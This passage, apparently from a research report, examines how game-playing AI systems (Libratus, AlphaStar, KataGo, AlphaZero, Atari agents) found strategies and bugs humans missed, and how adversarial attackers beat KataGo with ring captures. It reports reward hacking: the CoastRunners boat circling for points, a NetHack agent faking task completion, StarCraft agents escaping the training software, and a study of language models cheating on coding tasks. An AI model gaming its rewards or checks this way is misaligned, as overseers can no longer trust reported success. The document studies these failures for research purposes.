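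Poker players had a better reason to distrust Libratus's overbets, because a huge bet works only with the right mix of hands. Suppose that in the last round of betting, a player holds either an unbeatable hand or nothing, and bets b into a pot of p. The opponent risks b to win p + b. If a share x of these bets are bluffs, calling breaks even when x(p + b) = (1 − x)b, so

x = b/(p + 2b).

Bluffing, in turn, breaks even when the opponent calls with probability p/(p + b).

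| Bet into a pot of $200 | Share of bets that should be bluffs | How often the opponent should call |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 25% | 67% |
| $200 | 33% | 50% |
| $10,000 | 49.5% | 2% |

With the largest bet, the player can bluff nearly half the time and still win the pot 98% of the time. Players who overbet only with strong hands gain little because opponents learn to fold, while those who overbet at random lose heavily to opponents who wait for a good hand. Professionals therefore couldn't learn how well the bet works with the right hands by watching bad players overbet.

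At the end of each day, Libratus's opponents received a log of every hand the program had held, whereas players normally see perhaps a third of an opponent's hands. Noam Brown recalls that overbetting was one of the main things the professionals said they would do more of. He says it has since become much more popular in high-stakes games.

Experts have been slower to adopt Diplodocus's naval Germany. Fleets are of little use for defending Germany, so the plan relies entirely on attacking Scandinavia while France leaves Germany's western border alone. Most people playing France did so, because they didn't see a Germany full of fleets as a threat. The strategy therefore depended partly on other players' habits and might do worse if it became common.

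Markus Zijlstra, the expert who still finds the full opening too risky, has adopted a milder version of the program's style. When under attack, Zijlstra now tries to take easily defended areas, such as Scandinavia and Iberia, before protecting the home centres where a country builds its units. This helped Zijlstra match the program's results for a long time in one tournament. Diplodocus once went much further as England, abandoning its entire homeland and later recapturing it. Experienced players learn to wait and see who is friendly, which makes their results more consistent. The program's objective was a good average result, so an occasional disaster mattered less.

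In StarCraft II, people disputed whether AlphaStar won through strategy or through its control of individual units. In the private matches it won in December 2018, it averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than either of its professional opponents. But during battles it briefly exceeded 1,000, and its actions were more precise than a person's. In one game it used stalkers to beat MaNa's immortals, which normally defeat stalkers, by attacking from several sides and pulling back damaged units. Every professional knows that saving damaged units is worthwhile, but it is difficult to do in several places at once.

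This kind of execution advantage also changes which strategies are best. An army of stalkers may be a good choice only for a player with AlphaStar's control, so people who copied it would learn little. DeepMind later restricted the program to a camera view and at most 22 actions in any five seconds. That version still ranked above 99.8% of active players, which is better evidence that its strategy was strong.

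Dario Wünsch, a professional known as TLO who lost to the earlier version, said that it used strategies he had not thought of. This is first-hand evidence that the strategies surprised him, but not that professionals later used them. In Dota 2, the best-documented example is the exchange of safe lanes, which professionals had already adopted.

### Seventy years of professional Go

Individual cases can't show how much experts changed overall. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*. They analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players, taken from the first 60 moves of games played from 1950 to 2021. For each position, the Go program KataGo chose its own move, then estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the one the player made. The quality of the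 player's move is 100 minus the difference between the two estimates in percentage points. If KataGo gives its own move a 52% chance of winning and the player's move 49%, the player's move scores 97.

The quality of experts' moves changed little from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply. After superhuman programs arrived in 2016 and 2017, a typical move was about 0.6 points better than before. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so the gain adds up to roughly 18 points against an opponent who has not improved.

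These are points on KataGo's scale, and an advantage affects the result less in games between people. *PGD* (Gao, 2022) compares KataGo's estimates with the results of 98,043 professional games under different values of komi, the points White receives for moving second. KataGo gives Black a 64% chance of winning when komi is 4.5 and 39% when it is 7.5, a difference of 25 percentage points. Black won 55.5% of the professional games with a komi of 4.5 and 46.9% of those with 7.5, a difference of less than nine. Players and periods differ between the two groups, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that 18 points on KataGo's scale might correspond to about six in professional results.

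Shin and colleagues also measured novelty by finding the first move in each game that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game in the database. If this was move 10, the game's novelty score is 60 − 10 = 50. The score tends to fall over the years because a growing database leaves fewer new sequences to find. But it rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, which means professionals were leaving known sequences earlier.

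TechPlugged's *AlphaGo Spurs Creativity in Human Go Players, Study Shows* reports that 88% of games in 2018 had a combination of moves that nobody had seen before, up from 63% in 2015. These percentages presumably refer to an early part of the game, because Shin and colleagues found that 99% of opening sequences are new by move 21.

The quality of these new moves also changed. The table shows their average quality relative to other moves before the programs arrived, adjusted for the player and the move number.

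| Kind of move | Before superhuman programs | After |
|---|---|---|
| First new move of a game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

Before the programs appeared, professionals lost a little on average when they left the known sequences, so their caution was reasonable. Afterwards, their new moves were almost as good as their other moves.

The study's title suggests that novelty improved human play, but the new moves can directly account for only about 3% of the total improvement. Their share is small, despite their larger gain, because there is only one such move per game, or about one in 60 of the moves studied. They may also have helped indirectly, for instance by leading to positions that the player understood better than the opponent did. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement.

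### Copying or understanding

An earlier study, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020), dates the change more precisely. It used the program Leela Zero to assess 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals between January 2014 and March 2020. The average move lowered the player's estimated chance of winning by about 3.5 percentage points compared with the program's choice. This gap barely changed in the 19 months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. It fell markedly after October 2017, when Leela Zero became freely available and similar programs followed. The improvement was concentrated in the first 50 moves of the game, with no clear change from move 51 to move 140.

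The 2020 study attributes this timing to players being able to see the programs' reasoning. DeepMind had shown only the moves AlphaGo played. With the free programs, a player can try any move in any position and see the estimated chance of winning and how the game might continue. The programs don't explain these calculations, so players still have to work out why a move scores well.

The free programs also provided far more examples than the few AlphaGo games DeepMind had published, so the timing alone doesn't show how much of the improvement came from seeing the reasoning and how much from having more material to study. There is clearer evidence that access to the programs mattered, since professionals who couldn't learn from them because of military service showed no improvement.

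Some of the improvement is imitation. Gao finds that after 2016, professionals chose KataGo's top-ranked move much more often in the first 50 moves. Agreement on later moves rose far less, because positions by then vary too much for players to prepare for them.

Shin and colleagues tested whether memorising the programs' moves could explain all of the improvement in their larger study. About 60% of the professionals' moves differed from KataGo's choice, and the quality of these moves rose too. Quality also rose for moves 21 to 50, when almost every board is new to the players, and for replies to opponents who had just departed from the program's preferred line. The researchers then added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the database and dated them just before the change, so that sequences copied from such games would no longer count as new. Adding these moves hardly changed the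 rise in novelty.

Players had therefore learned something they could apply to unfamiliar positions. The tests don't rule out a looser kind of imitation, such as learning which shapes the programs favour without knowing why. People have always learned Go from stronger players partly this way.

### New corner patterns, less variety

The clearest evidence that professionals had overlooked something comes from joseki, the standard corner sequences in Go. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) used records of nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021, containing about 15 million moves, and treated the first eight alternating moves of a joseki as one pattern. After Leela, the first strong public program, came out in February 2017, a pattern that had almost never appeared in professional games became the most common and soon made up 18.7% of the total. The old favourites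 quickly became rare. By a program's estimates, the new patterns are also better balanced, so neither player gives much away.

But players also converged on fewer patterns. The four most common made up 8% to 13% of the total each year before 2017, and their share then rose to as much as 37%. Choi and colleagues also use a standard measure of concentration, the sum of the squares of all the patterns' shares. It rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, which is equivalent to going from 200 equally common patterns to 20.

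The strongest players converged the most. The ten most common patterns in 2021 made up 66.8% of the patterns that the top tenth of players used, compared with 52.6% for the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues suggest that stronger players are better at working out why a program's moves are good and how to continue from them. Players also spent less time on these patterns and more on later stages of the game, where preparation helps less.

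Convergence also means that players explore fewer ideas independently, so the community is less likely to find something the programs have missed. Lee Sedol objects for a different reason, saying that Go is no longer an art if players copy their moves "from an answer key" (MIT Technology Review, quoted on the TalkChess forum, 2026).

Over a longer period, the programs' influence on openings looks smaller. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, examined 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024, concentrating on Black's first move and White's reply. Of 16,902 possible pairs, players had used only 256, and eight of those cover 90% of the games. To measure variety, Beheim calculates the effective number of openings,

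D = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of games that begin with opening i. If ten openings are equally common, D is 10. If one opening accounts for 91% of games and nine others for 1% each, D is only about 1.65.

This number reached about 26 before the Second World War. In the early 1930s, young professionals such as Kitani Minoru and Go Seigen tried radically new openings. Most of these openings had fallen out of use by the early 1990s. Variety fell to its lowest level in 2012, four years before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, and rose moderately when the programs arrived.

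Beheim describes the programs' effect as modest and short-lived, because year-to-year change jumped in 2018 and then returned to its earlier level. But that measure compares each year only with the year before, so it would also jump and then fall if players switched to new openings in 2018 and kept them. A better reason to call the effect modest is that no new families of openings appeared. Programs that learned without human games also arrived at many of the openings people already preferred.

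These findings are compatible with those of Choi and colleagues, because the first two moves can stay the same while the next eight in a corner change completely. The programs seem to have confirmed many of the professionals' broad choices but changed much of the detail.

The two studies point to different causes for the loss of variety. Beheim notes that openings became less varied as players moved from many small communities into a few large ones and the internet connected them. This could explain the decline before 2012. Concentration in the corners, however, had been stable for about 15 years before it jumped in 2017, so the programs are the most likely cause of that change. Choi and colleagues had no comparison group of professionals without access to programs, so they can't completely rule out the effect of other changes in the same period.

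People also copy each other, which can magnify a small influence, so a move can disappear even if it loses no more games than its rivals. Beheim describes an opening move that gained popularity in the late 1980s and early 1990s and had a respectable win rate. In 1996 Go Seigen, by then one of the century's most admired players, called it poor compared with the alternatives, and it disappeared from professional play.

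Chess players copy each other too. In *Cultural transmission of move choice in chess*, Lappo, Rosenberg and Feldman (2023) analysed 3.45 million games from 1971 to 2019 and found that changes in the popularity of some moves fit a model in which players imitate successful moves or famous players. They suggest that chess programs and online broadcasts may have contributed to this. If a champion learns a move from a program and others copy the champion, game records will show the move spreading but not how each player learned it.

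### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether experts can learn a machine's ideas. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, they looked for ideas in AlphaZero's chess network that were absent from human games, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

1. For a given position, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero's search preferred with others that it considered worse.
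2. They looked for a list of numbers, v, that separates the two. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's internal activity at the same step of a preferred and a worse continuation, v must satisfy v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step. If AlphaZero's plan is to prevent something, the inequality is reversed. Among the lists that qualify, they chose the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to set most of the numbers to zero. They call the result a concept.
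3. They kept only concepts containing information that was present in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones.
4. They also required a concept to be teachable, meaning that examples of it helped another AI agent to improve faster in such positions.

Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then saw AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. The scores come from an earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), which gives them as percentages.

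| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

All four players improved, and their combined score rose from 13 to 24 out of 52. But the fourth player solved only one more puzzle, and no comparison group solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's moves. The second set may have been easier, since Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles varied in difficulty. The players may also have simply learned to expect a surprising answer.

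The individual puzzles show more clearly what the grandmasters had missed. In one, AlphaZero gains space on both sides of the board, although one of the pawn advances exposes its own king. The grandmaster who missed this plan called part of it "not natural" after seeing it. This player solved none of the four puzzles on that concept at first, and two of four new ones later. In another position, AlphaZero retreats its queen and slowly regroups on the other side, which is the only plan that keeps its advantage. Most chess players would capture with a rook to continue attacking the enemy king. Every grandmaster knows queen retreats and pawn advances, but AlphaZero used them where they go against the usual principles.

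One concept that did not transfer puts space and active pieces ahead of material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle on this concept before the training, but missed it in a new puzzle afterwards. The grandmaster had considered the right move but rejected it because Black could reply by trying to keep extra material.

In other puzzles too, grandmasters in the final stage often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their written comments but then chose a different one, which counted as wrong. Schut and colleagues suspect that they fell back on more familiar strategies. The scores may therefore understate what the grandmasters had learned to notice.

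## Bugs and glitches found by agents and by human players

Chess and Go players know which moves are legal, even if they misjudge how good some of them are, but a video game's code may allow things that even its programmers don't know about. Agents and human players have both found strategies that use such unknown behavior. But people overlook bugs for several reasons, only some of which involve how much they explore.

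### A million points in Q\*bert

In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colours while avoiding enemies. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained agents on this and seven other Atari games. They used an evolution strategy, a trial-and-error method from the 1970s that learns from scores without working out which actions earned them.

1. The program starts with a neural network of 1.7 million random numbers.
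2. It makes 798 copies and adds random noise to each.
3. Every copy plays one game.
4. The program averages the 50 copies with the best scores, giving more weight to the better ones. The result is the next network.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4. A thousand rounds take about 800,000 games.

One trained agent completed the first level and then jumped from cube to cube, apparently at random. For reasons the researchers did not know, the game did not advance to the second level, and the cubes blinked while the score climbed to nearly a million.

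The agent did not find the bug reliably. In the three training runs with the researchers' chosen settings, the final networks averaged 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137 points, so only one can have used the bug regularly. When training was at most a fifth complete, no run averaged more than 8,000 points. Even the successful network triggered the bug in only 8 of its 30 test games, which differed in how long the agent stood idle at the start.

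Step 4 helps explain how a bug triggered by accident can become part of a network's strategy. With the published weights, the best copy contributes about 8% of the change to the next network, four times what it would contribute under equal weights. If one copy triggers the bug, all 798 copies in the next round start slightly closer to that copy's behaviour. The program doesn't need a way to detect the bug. A person who triggers a bug by accident may not remember which buttons they pressed, but a network can repeat a long series of moves exactly. Some of the trained networks got the same score in all 30 test games.

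The same method missed things that most players would notice quickly. In the submarine game Seaquest, most runs produced an agent that dived to the bottom and fired left and right until it ran out of oxygen. This strategy scored much better than random play, and small changes to the network rarely improved on it.

### Had people already found the bug?

According to the BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game*, nobody had previously discovered the bug. Chrabaszcz and colleagues only called their agents' solutions novel and did not say that no player had seen the bug. Warren Davis, who worked on the original arcade game, told the BBC that the behaviour "certainly doesn't look right". But the researchers had used the Atari 2600 version, whose code Davis did not know, and he doubted that the arcade game would do the same. His reaction therefore doesn't show whether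 people who played at home had seen the bug.

Some of those people discussed the bug on the AtariAge forum. In a thread by mckafka99 (2018), a player called FujiSkunk remembered the bug happening often enough to be sure it was a fault in the game. When FujiSkunk pulled on the joystick during the end-of-level bonus, hoping to get moving early in the next level, the character would sometimes jump off the bottom of the pyramid and die. FujiSkunk never noticed the extra points. In another thread, by LS650 (2018), a second player recalled seeing the bug once on a real console without knowing the cause.

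Both players posted after the news broke and a video was available, which may have influenced their memories. Another forum member had played the game a lot without seeing the bug. But within about a month, a player called gsampson35 reproduced it on a console by copying the agent's moves, pausing for a split second when the level ended, and then moving within the bottom two rows. This shows that the bug was not limited to the researchers' emulator (software that imitates the console), where some players had suspected a fault. The method also fits FujiSkunk's account of moving the joystick at the end of a level and falling off the bottom.

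People had therefore probably run into the bug before the agent did, but none described using it to score. FujiSkunk noticed that the next level had strange colours but missed the points. Strange colours would not have affected the agent's training, which keeps only behaviour that raises the score. Agents are thus more likely than human players to keep using a glitch that scores points, but less likely to notice one that only looks odd.

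The likely cause is simple enough that somebody reading the code might have found it. In July 2020, forum member ChildOfCv suggested that an enemy can end up one row below the pyramid. The game would then write the enemy's position into the next piece of memory, which holds the countdown for the level bonus, so the countdown would never reach zero and the game would keep awarding points. ChildOfCv had not yet tested this theory.

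The agents found a second way to score points indefinitely. An agent waits until an enemy is next to it, then jumps off the pyramid, and the enemy follows. The agent loses a life, but killing the enemy gives it enough points to earn another. FujiSkunk described nearly the same trick in the forum thread.

### Exploits that players have no reason to want

Human players may know how to collect points indefinitely and still prefer to play the game as intended. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players score by hitting targets along the course, and OpenAI had assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but its average score was 20%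 higher than that of human players.

CoastRunners is good evidence that designers overlook loopholes but weak evidence that players would, because the human players were presumably trying to win the race. To compare how well people and agents search, researchers would have to ask people to get the highest possible score and not worry about finishing. People do find such loopholes when they want points. One AtariAge member mentioned a glitch in the treasure room of Montezuma's Revenge, another Atari 2600 game, that can fill the score display with nines.

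An agent trained to play Minecraft learned an exploit that would be worthless to a human player. According to Dharna and colleagues, a player who clicks on an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory quickly enough can make the item appear without building it. The item is unusable, but the agent still received a reward for it. The agent collected these rewards and, probably as a result, failed to learn to make even a wooden pickaxe.

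Another version of the agent did not fall into the trap. It had trained only on videos of the first few minutes of human games, when players make basic tools properly. Those human habits protected it from a useless exploit, though such habits can also hide a valuable one.

### Exploits in the training software

Ordinary players could not have found some famous exploits because they existed only in the software that researchers built around a game. One research team set up small battles in StarCraft II in which a separate agent controlled each unit. Jakob Foerster recalls, in the collection by Dharna and colleagues, that rewards rose in the first experiments as if the agents were learning to fight. When the researchers watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area where the research software controlled them. StarCraft II's built-in computer player then took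 over and fought for them.

The team changed the boundary to stop this. They also tried rewarding agents for damaging the enemy. Some enemy units have shields that recover over time, so the agents let the shields recover and damaged them again instead of destroying the units.

In NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, researchers gave agents the task of reaching the Oracle, a character who lives somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels. One agent succeeded 40% of the time without leaving the first level. It killed and ate a yellow mold, which causes hallucinations that make monsters look like other characters. When a nearby monster looked like the Oracle, the training software counted the task as complete.

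Earlier learning methods had not found this exploit. The researchers suspect that their agent explored more deeply because a language model had helped define its rewards, which favoured whatever looked like progress in the game. A search that finds no exploits may therefore simply have been too weak. In the Minecraft case, an agent benefited from ignoring some human knowledge, but here human knowledge, supplied through the language model, seems to have helped the agent find the exploit.

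These cases cannot show that agents explore better than a human community, because no community had explored the software. The same is true of box surfing in hide-and-seek, which took place in a world researchers built for the experiment. For a fairer comparison, we need games that many people have spent years exploring.

### How speedrunners find glitches

Speedrunners try to finish a game as fast as possible. A glitch that skips part of a level can cut their time more than months of practice would, so they have a strong reason to look for glitches and share videos of them. They are probably the closest human equivalent to an agent trained to find exploits.

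Even so, players discover some glitches by accident. In 2013, a speedrunner called DOTA_Teabag was playing Super Mario 64 (1996) when Mario suddenly shot up to a higher platform in the level Tick Tock Clock. Nobody had reported this glitch before, according to Guinness World Records' *Largest reward offered for a videogame glitch*. The Escapist reports that in August 2015 the player pannenkoek2012, who had tried and failed to reproduce it, offered 1,000 dollars to anyone who could. According to Nintendo Life (2021), nobody ever saw it again.

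Later tests suggest that a single bit of Mario's stored height flipped inside the console, but they don't explain why. Hackaday (2021) reports that changing this bit, which turns the height from C5837800 to C4837800 in hexadecimal, produces a matching jump. The console stores the height in a format in which this bit helps set the number's scale. Flipping it divides the height by four, from −4,207 to −1,051.75, which moves Mario up by about 3,155 units.

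According to Hackaday, the leading theory is a cosmic ray, a particle from space that can disturb a computer's memory. IFLScience considers this possible but extremely unlikely, and mentions a warm console or a tilted cartridge as alternatives. The person who reproduced the effect by changing the bit called the cosmic-ray explanation "a bit far-fetched". Fans have since reconstructed the game's source code and found nothing in it that would cause the jump.

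If a hardware fault flipped the bit, the warp is not a strategy, because no sequence of button presses will produce it. An agent playing in a perfectly reliable emulator would never find it. Speedrunners who saw only the video couldn't tell the warp from a real trick, and spent years on it.

Players also search more deliberately with frame-by-frame tools, which let them pause an emulator after every frame, try an input, and go back if it doesn't help. The player pannenkoek2012 used these tools to become the first person to collect the "Impossible Coin" in Super Mario 64, 18 years after the game came out. The tools remove limits of speed and precision, so players can test ideas that nobody could carry out in live play. But players still have to choose which ideas to test, and may spend hours on a few seconds of the game.

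### Crashing Tetris

Some bugs stay hidden because nobody can play well enough to reach them. In the 1989 Tetris for the Nintendo Entertainment System (NES), the blocks fall so fast from level 29 that, at the first Classic Tetris World Championship in 2010, people assumed nobody could play on, according to Guinness World Records' *First player to reach the killscreen in Tetris (NES)*. Two new ways of pressing the buttons made it possible to play on. In hypertapping, players vibrate their fingers to tap a button rapidly, which moves a block faster than holding the button down. In rolling, which is faster still, players drum several fingers on the back of the controller to push it against a finger on the front.

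| Year | Player | Level reached |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Human, by hypertapping | 30 |
| 2018 | Human, by hypertapping | 35 |
| 2021 | StackRabbit, a program, on a modified game | 237, where the game crashed |
| 2022 | Human, by rolling | 95 |
| December 2023 | Willis Gibson, aged 13, by rolling | 157, where the game crashed |

Most of these dates come from Hamilton (2024), *After almost 40 years, someone finally beat 'Tetris'*. Tom's Hardware dates StackRabbit, which Greg Cannon wrote, to 2021.

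The crash comes from an inefficient way of adding up points. biggieblog's *Celebrating the first NES Tetris game crash*, by a competitive player, explains that clearing a single line is worth 40 points times one more than the level number. Instead of multiplying, the game adds 40 points repeatedly, which takes 156 additions at level 155. Single lines take the longest to add because they also change the last digits of the score. The code that draws the screen can then interrupt before the adding is finished, and the game loses its place in its instructions.

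A player who enters level 155 by clearing a single line always crashes the game, while most later opportunities cause a crash only some of the time. Gibson entered that level by clearing three lines at once, so he missed the guaranteed crash. He had to keep playing until he froze the game by clearing a single line on level 157, about 45 minutes after he started.

StackRabbit crashed the game about two years before Gibson did, but its crash did not show players where to find one. It played a version with modified scoring, which changed when crashes could happen and, according to biggieblog, misled players for a long time. Hamilton gives the program more credit because its runs showed that very specific events could trigger a crash. Players then worked out the conditions in the original game and listed them in a large spreadsheet.

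Players therefore already knew about the bug by December 2023. Two days before Gibson's success, another leading player had begun a series of live attempts with the word "crash" in the title. But people lacked the skill to survive long enough to reach the crash, especially on levels where another bug makes some of the blocks almost as dark as the background. In terms of the theory, reaching the crash took a very long sequence of moves, and better technique made this easier for people, as speed had for StackRabbit.

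### How many searches failed?

These cases show that both agents and people can find bugs that designers missed. They don't show how often either succeeds, because successful searches make good stories and people seldom write up failed ones. Dharna and colleagues drew on the work of more than 100 researchers, but chose accounts with surprising results. They checked the accounts with the people involved where they could, which makes the individual stories more reliable but doesn't make the collection representative.

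The Q\*bert study is unusual in giving enough information for a rough count of how often agents learned to exploit a bug. Chrabaszcz and colleagues list final scores from 48 full-length training runs, three for each of eight games with each of two evolution strategies. As far as they report, one of the 48 learned to exploit a bug. For Q\*bert with the successful method, that is one run in three, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. The video alone would give a different impression of how often this happens. The code notes, which liorfuks copied in *meta_pop*, tell users to rerun the agent until the bug appears and openly describe the video of all eight games as "cherry picked".

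For EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers assembled about 750 programming problems and 26 types of exploit, and used reinforcement learning to see whether language models would learn to cheat. It is a rare report of exploits being harder to elicit than expected. The researchers suspect that the models they chose do not readily carry cheating over from one problem to another. The result does not cleanly measure how often agents miss exploits, since a model that does not cheat may not have found the exploit or may not be inclined to use it.

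Researchers can also miss what their agents have found. Foerster's team discovered the StarCraft II exploit only by watching the battles, because the rising scores looked like progress. An agent may also trigger bugs that earn it no reward, so training doesn't reinforce them and the designers have no reason to notice them.

The evidence on human players has the same gaps. The bounty for the Super Mario 64 warp is informative partly because it made a failed search public, but most players who look for a glitch and find nothing don't announce it. Speedrunners date their records carefully, but there seems to be no systematic dataset of when each glitch was discovered and how long people had played by then.

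Knowing how long people have played a game would let researchers put an upper limit on how often an undiscovered glitch occurs. If people play for n hours and never see a certain glitch, its rate is probably below 3/n per hour (with 95% confidence, if the hours are independent). After a million hours, the limit is three occurrences per million hours. An agent that played in the same way for ten million hours could still encounter the glitch up to 30 times on average.

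But the calculation works only if players recognise and report the bugs they see. FujiSkunk had run into the Q\*bert bug repeatedly, yet a count based on reports published before 2018 might have recorded it as never seen.

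## Attacks on champion programs: what self-play fails to find

Strong Go programs also had a weakness that people noticed before anyone exploited it. They misjudged groups of stones that form a ring. David Wu, who created the Go program KataGo, recalls in RobertJasiek's forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* that the weakness came to light in about 2020 or 2021. He tested several other strong programs at the time, and they all had it. The first player known to have won games this way was an agent that Wang and colleagues trained solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against a version far stronger than any person.

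### Training against a single opponent

In self-play, both sides use the same network and therefore have the same blind spots. Wang and colleagues replaced one side with a fixed copy of KataGo, which they call the victim, and trained the other side against it.

1. The attacker starts with a random network. It can give KataGo's network any position and see the result, but it cannot look inside the network or change it.
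2. Before each move, the attacker searches 600 continuations. It uses its own network to choose its own moves in this search and KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
3. After each game, the attacker learns only from its own moves, because the aim is to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
4. Once the attacker wins often enough, it faces a later version of KataGo, and eventually versions that search more before each move.

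Without step 4, the attacker would lose almost every game at first. Timbers and colleagues' chess attacker failed for this reason. The Go attacker could also learn something from defeats, because its network predicts details such as which player will own each point on the board.

A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network predicted that it would win by an average of 135 points when it was one move from losing by 86 under the scoring rules for computer Go. Training this attacker took only 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo, but the attack failed when KataGo searched as few as 32 continuations per move.

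Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing early and trained a second attacker, using just under 14% of KataGo's training compute. This attacker found a much more robust trick and won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 continuations a move. When KataGo searched ten million, which takes more than an hour a move on a high-end home computer, the attacker won 72% of games. The 72% figure comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

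### The ring of stones

In Go, connected stones stay on the board as long as at least one point next to them is empty. The attacker places a small group of stones where KataGo is strong. The group looks doomed, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones. Over the next hundred moves or so, the attacker surrounds the ring from the outside. It then fills the last empty points and captures the whole ring, which decides the game.

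KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. In one game that Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, analysed in detail, KataGo could have saved its stones as late as move 189. Pelrine thinks someone who had played for only a few months might have found the saving move.

Wu suggests a cause in luigi's forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*. To judge whether a group is safe, the network may in effect follow the group's stones in every direction, adding up the empty points next to them until it reaches the ends. A ring has no ends, so the network may count the same points repeatedly and conclude that the group is very safe. Wu says this explanation is unproven. Wang and colleagues did find that KataGo's assessment can change dramatically when a single stone breaks the ring, even if the change barely affects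 the actual state of the game.

Wu estimates that such a shortcut gives the right answer in more than 99.9% of ordinary games, and a large ring is often safe anyway. Self-play therefore does little to correct the shortcut. If both sides wrongly evaluate a ring as safe, neither is likely to attack it, so the mistake rarely decides a game. More games of the same kind would add few examples of rings in danger.

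More search helps KataGo, but not enough to prevent its losses. Wang and colleagues took five positions from games that KataGo had lost while searching a million continuations per move. Each was the last position in its game from which KataGo could still have won. When they let it search a billion continuations, it still chose a losing move in all five.

The attacker is a poor Go player. A novice on the research team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. But without further training it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, so the weakness is not unique to KataGo.

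People can use the trick without a computer's help. After studying the attacker's games, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked program on the server. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. With that handicap, a human professional would almost never lose. Another player in RobertJasiek's thread mentions that an amateur ranked 5 kyu, well below expert level, also reported success with the trick.

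Many people could therefore have beaten the best Go programs if they had known what to try. Players had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited this weakness. They probably searched less hard than they would have for a strategy against human opponents, since they used KataGo mainly to practise and to analyse games. Wu, who knew about the misjudgement, describes the attacker as the first program to play for such positions. The attacker therefore turned a known misjudgement into a reliable way to win, though it started from random play and nobody told it about rings.

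KataGo also lost some accidental protection as it improved. Midway through its training, the attacker relied on a different trick, which also involved capturing a large group. This trick beat the strongest KataGo network playing without search, but worked less and less well against a much earlier version. Pelrine's analysis suggests that the earlier version didn't recognize the danger either, but made more defensive moves when it was ahead, as human beginners do, and some of these happened to save the group.

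### Three attempts at repair

From December 2022, Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions with rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of its games against the repaired program.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, retested this repair and tried two others. For one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. For the other, they trained a new program with a different type of neural network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, and Wu had suspected that this design caused the problem. The new program used a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached professional strength and won two of three games against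 professionals.

The table shows how new or retrained attackers did against each version.

| Version attacked | Continuations searched per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo before repair, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 (gift attack) | 512 | 91% |
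| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence, last attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All but one of these attackers used some kind of ring. The exception used the "gift" attack, which *Beyond the Board* (2024) illustrates with a sample position. KataGo lets the attacker capture two stones and then tries to capture one back. The rules forbid this recapture because it would repeat an earlier position, and the attacker uses the delay to rescue a group that had seemed lost. KataGo's network receives the list of forbidden moves as part of its input, so it had the information to avoid the trap.

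The repairs did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier attackers in the series, and the new attacker's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when KataGo searched 4,096 continuations instead of 512. But the new attacker needed less than 5% of the computing used to train the KataGo version it attacked, and it still used a ring. People barely notice the differences between these rings and can defend against all of them equally easily. The training seems to have taught KataGo particular examples rather than the general rule.

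Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely remaining cause, because changing the type of network did not help. They have not shown this directly, and they don't rule out that a larger transformer or another design would solve the problem. They are more hopeful about training against many more attacks, because defending against each known attack takes little computing. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as the defence. There seems to be no later published test of whether KataGo's continued training has removed the weakness.

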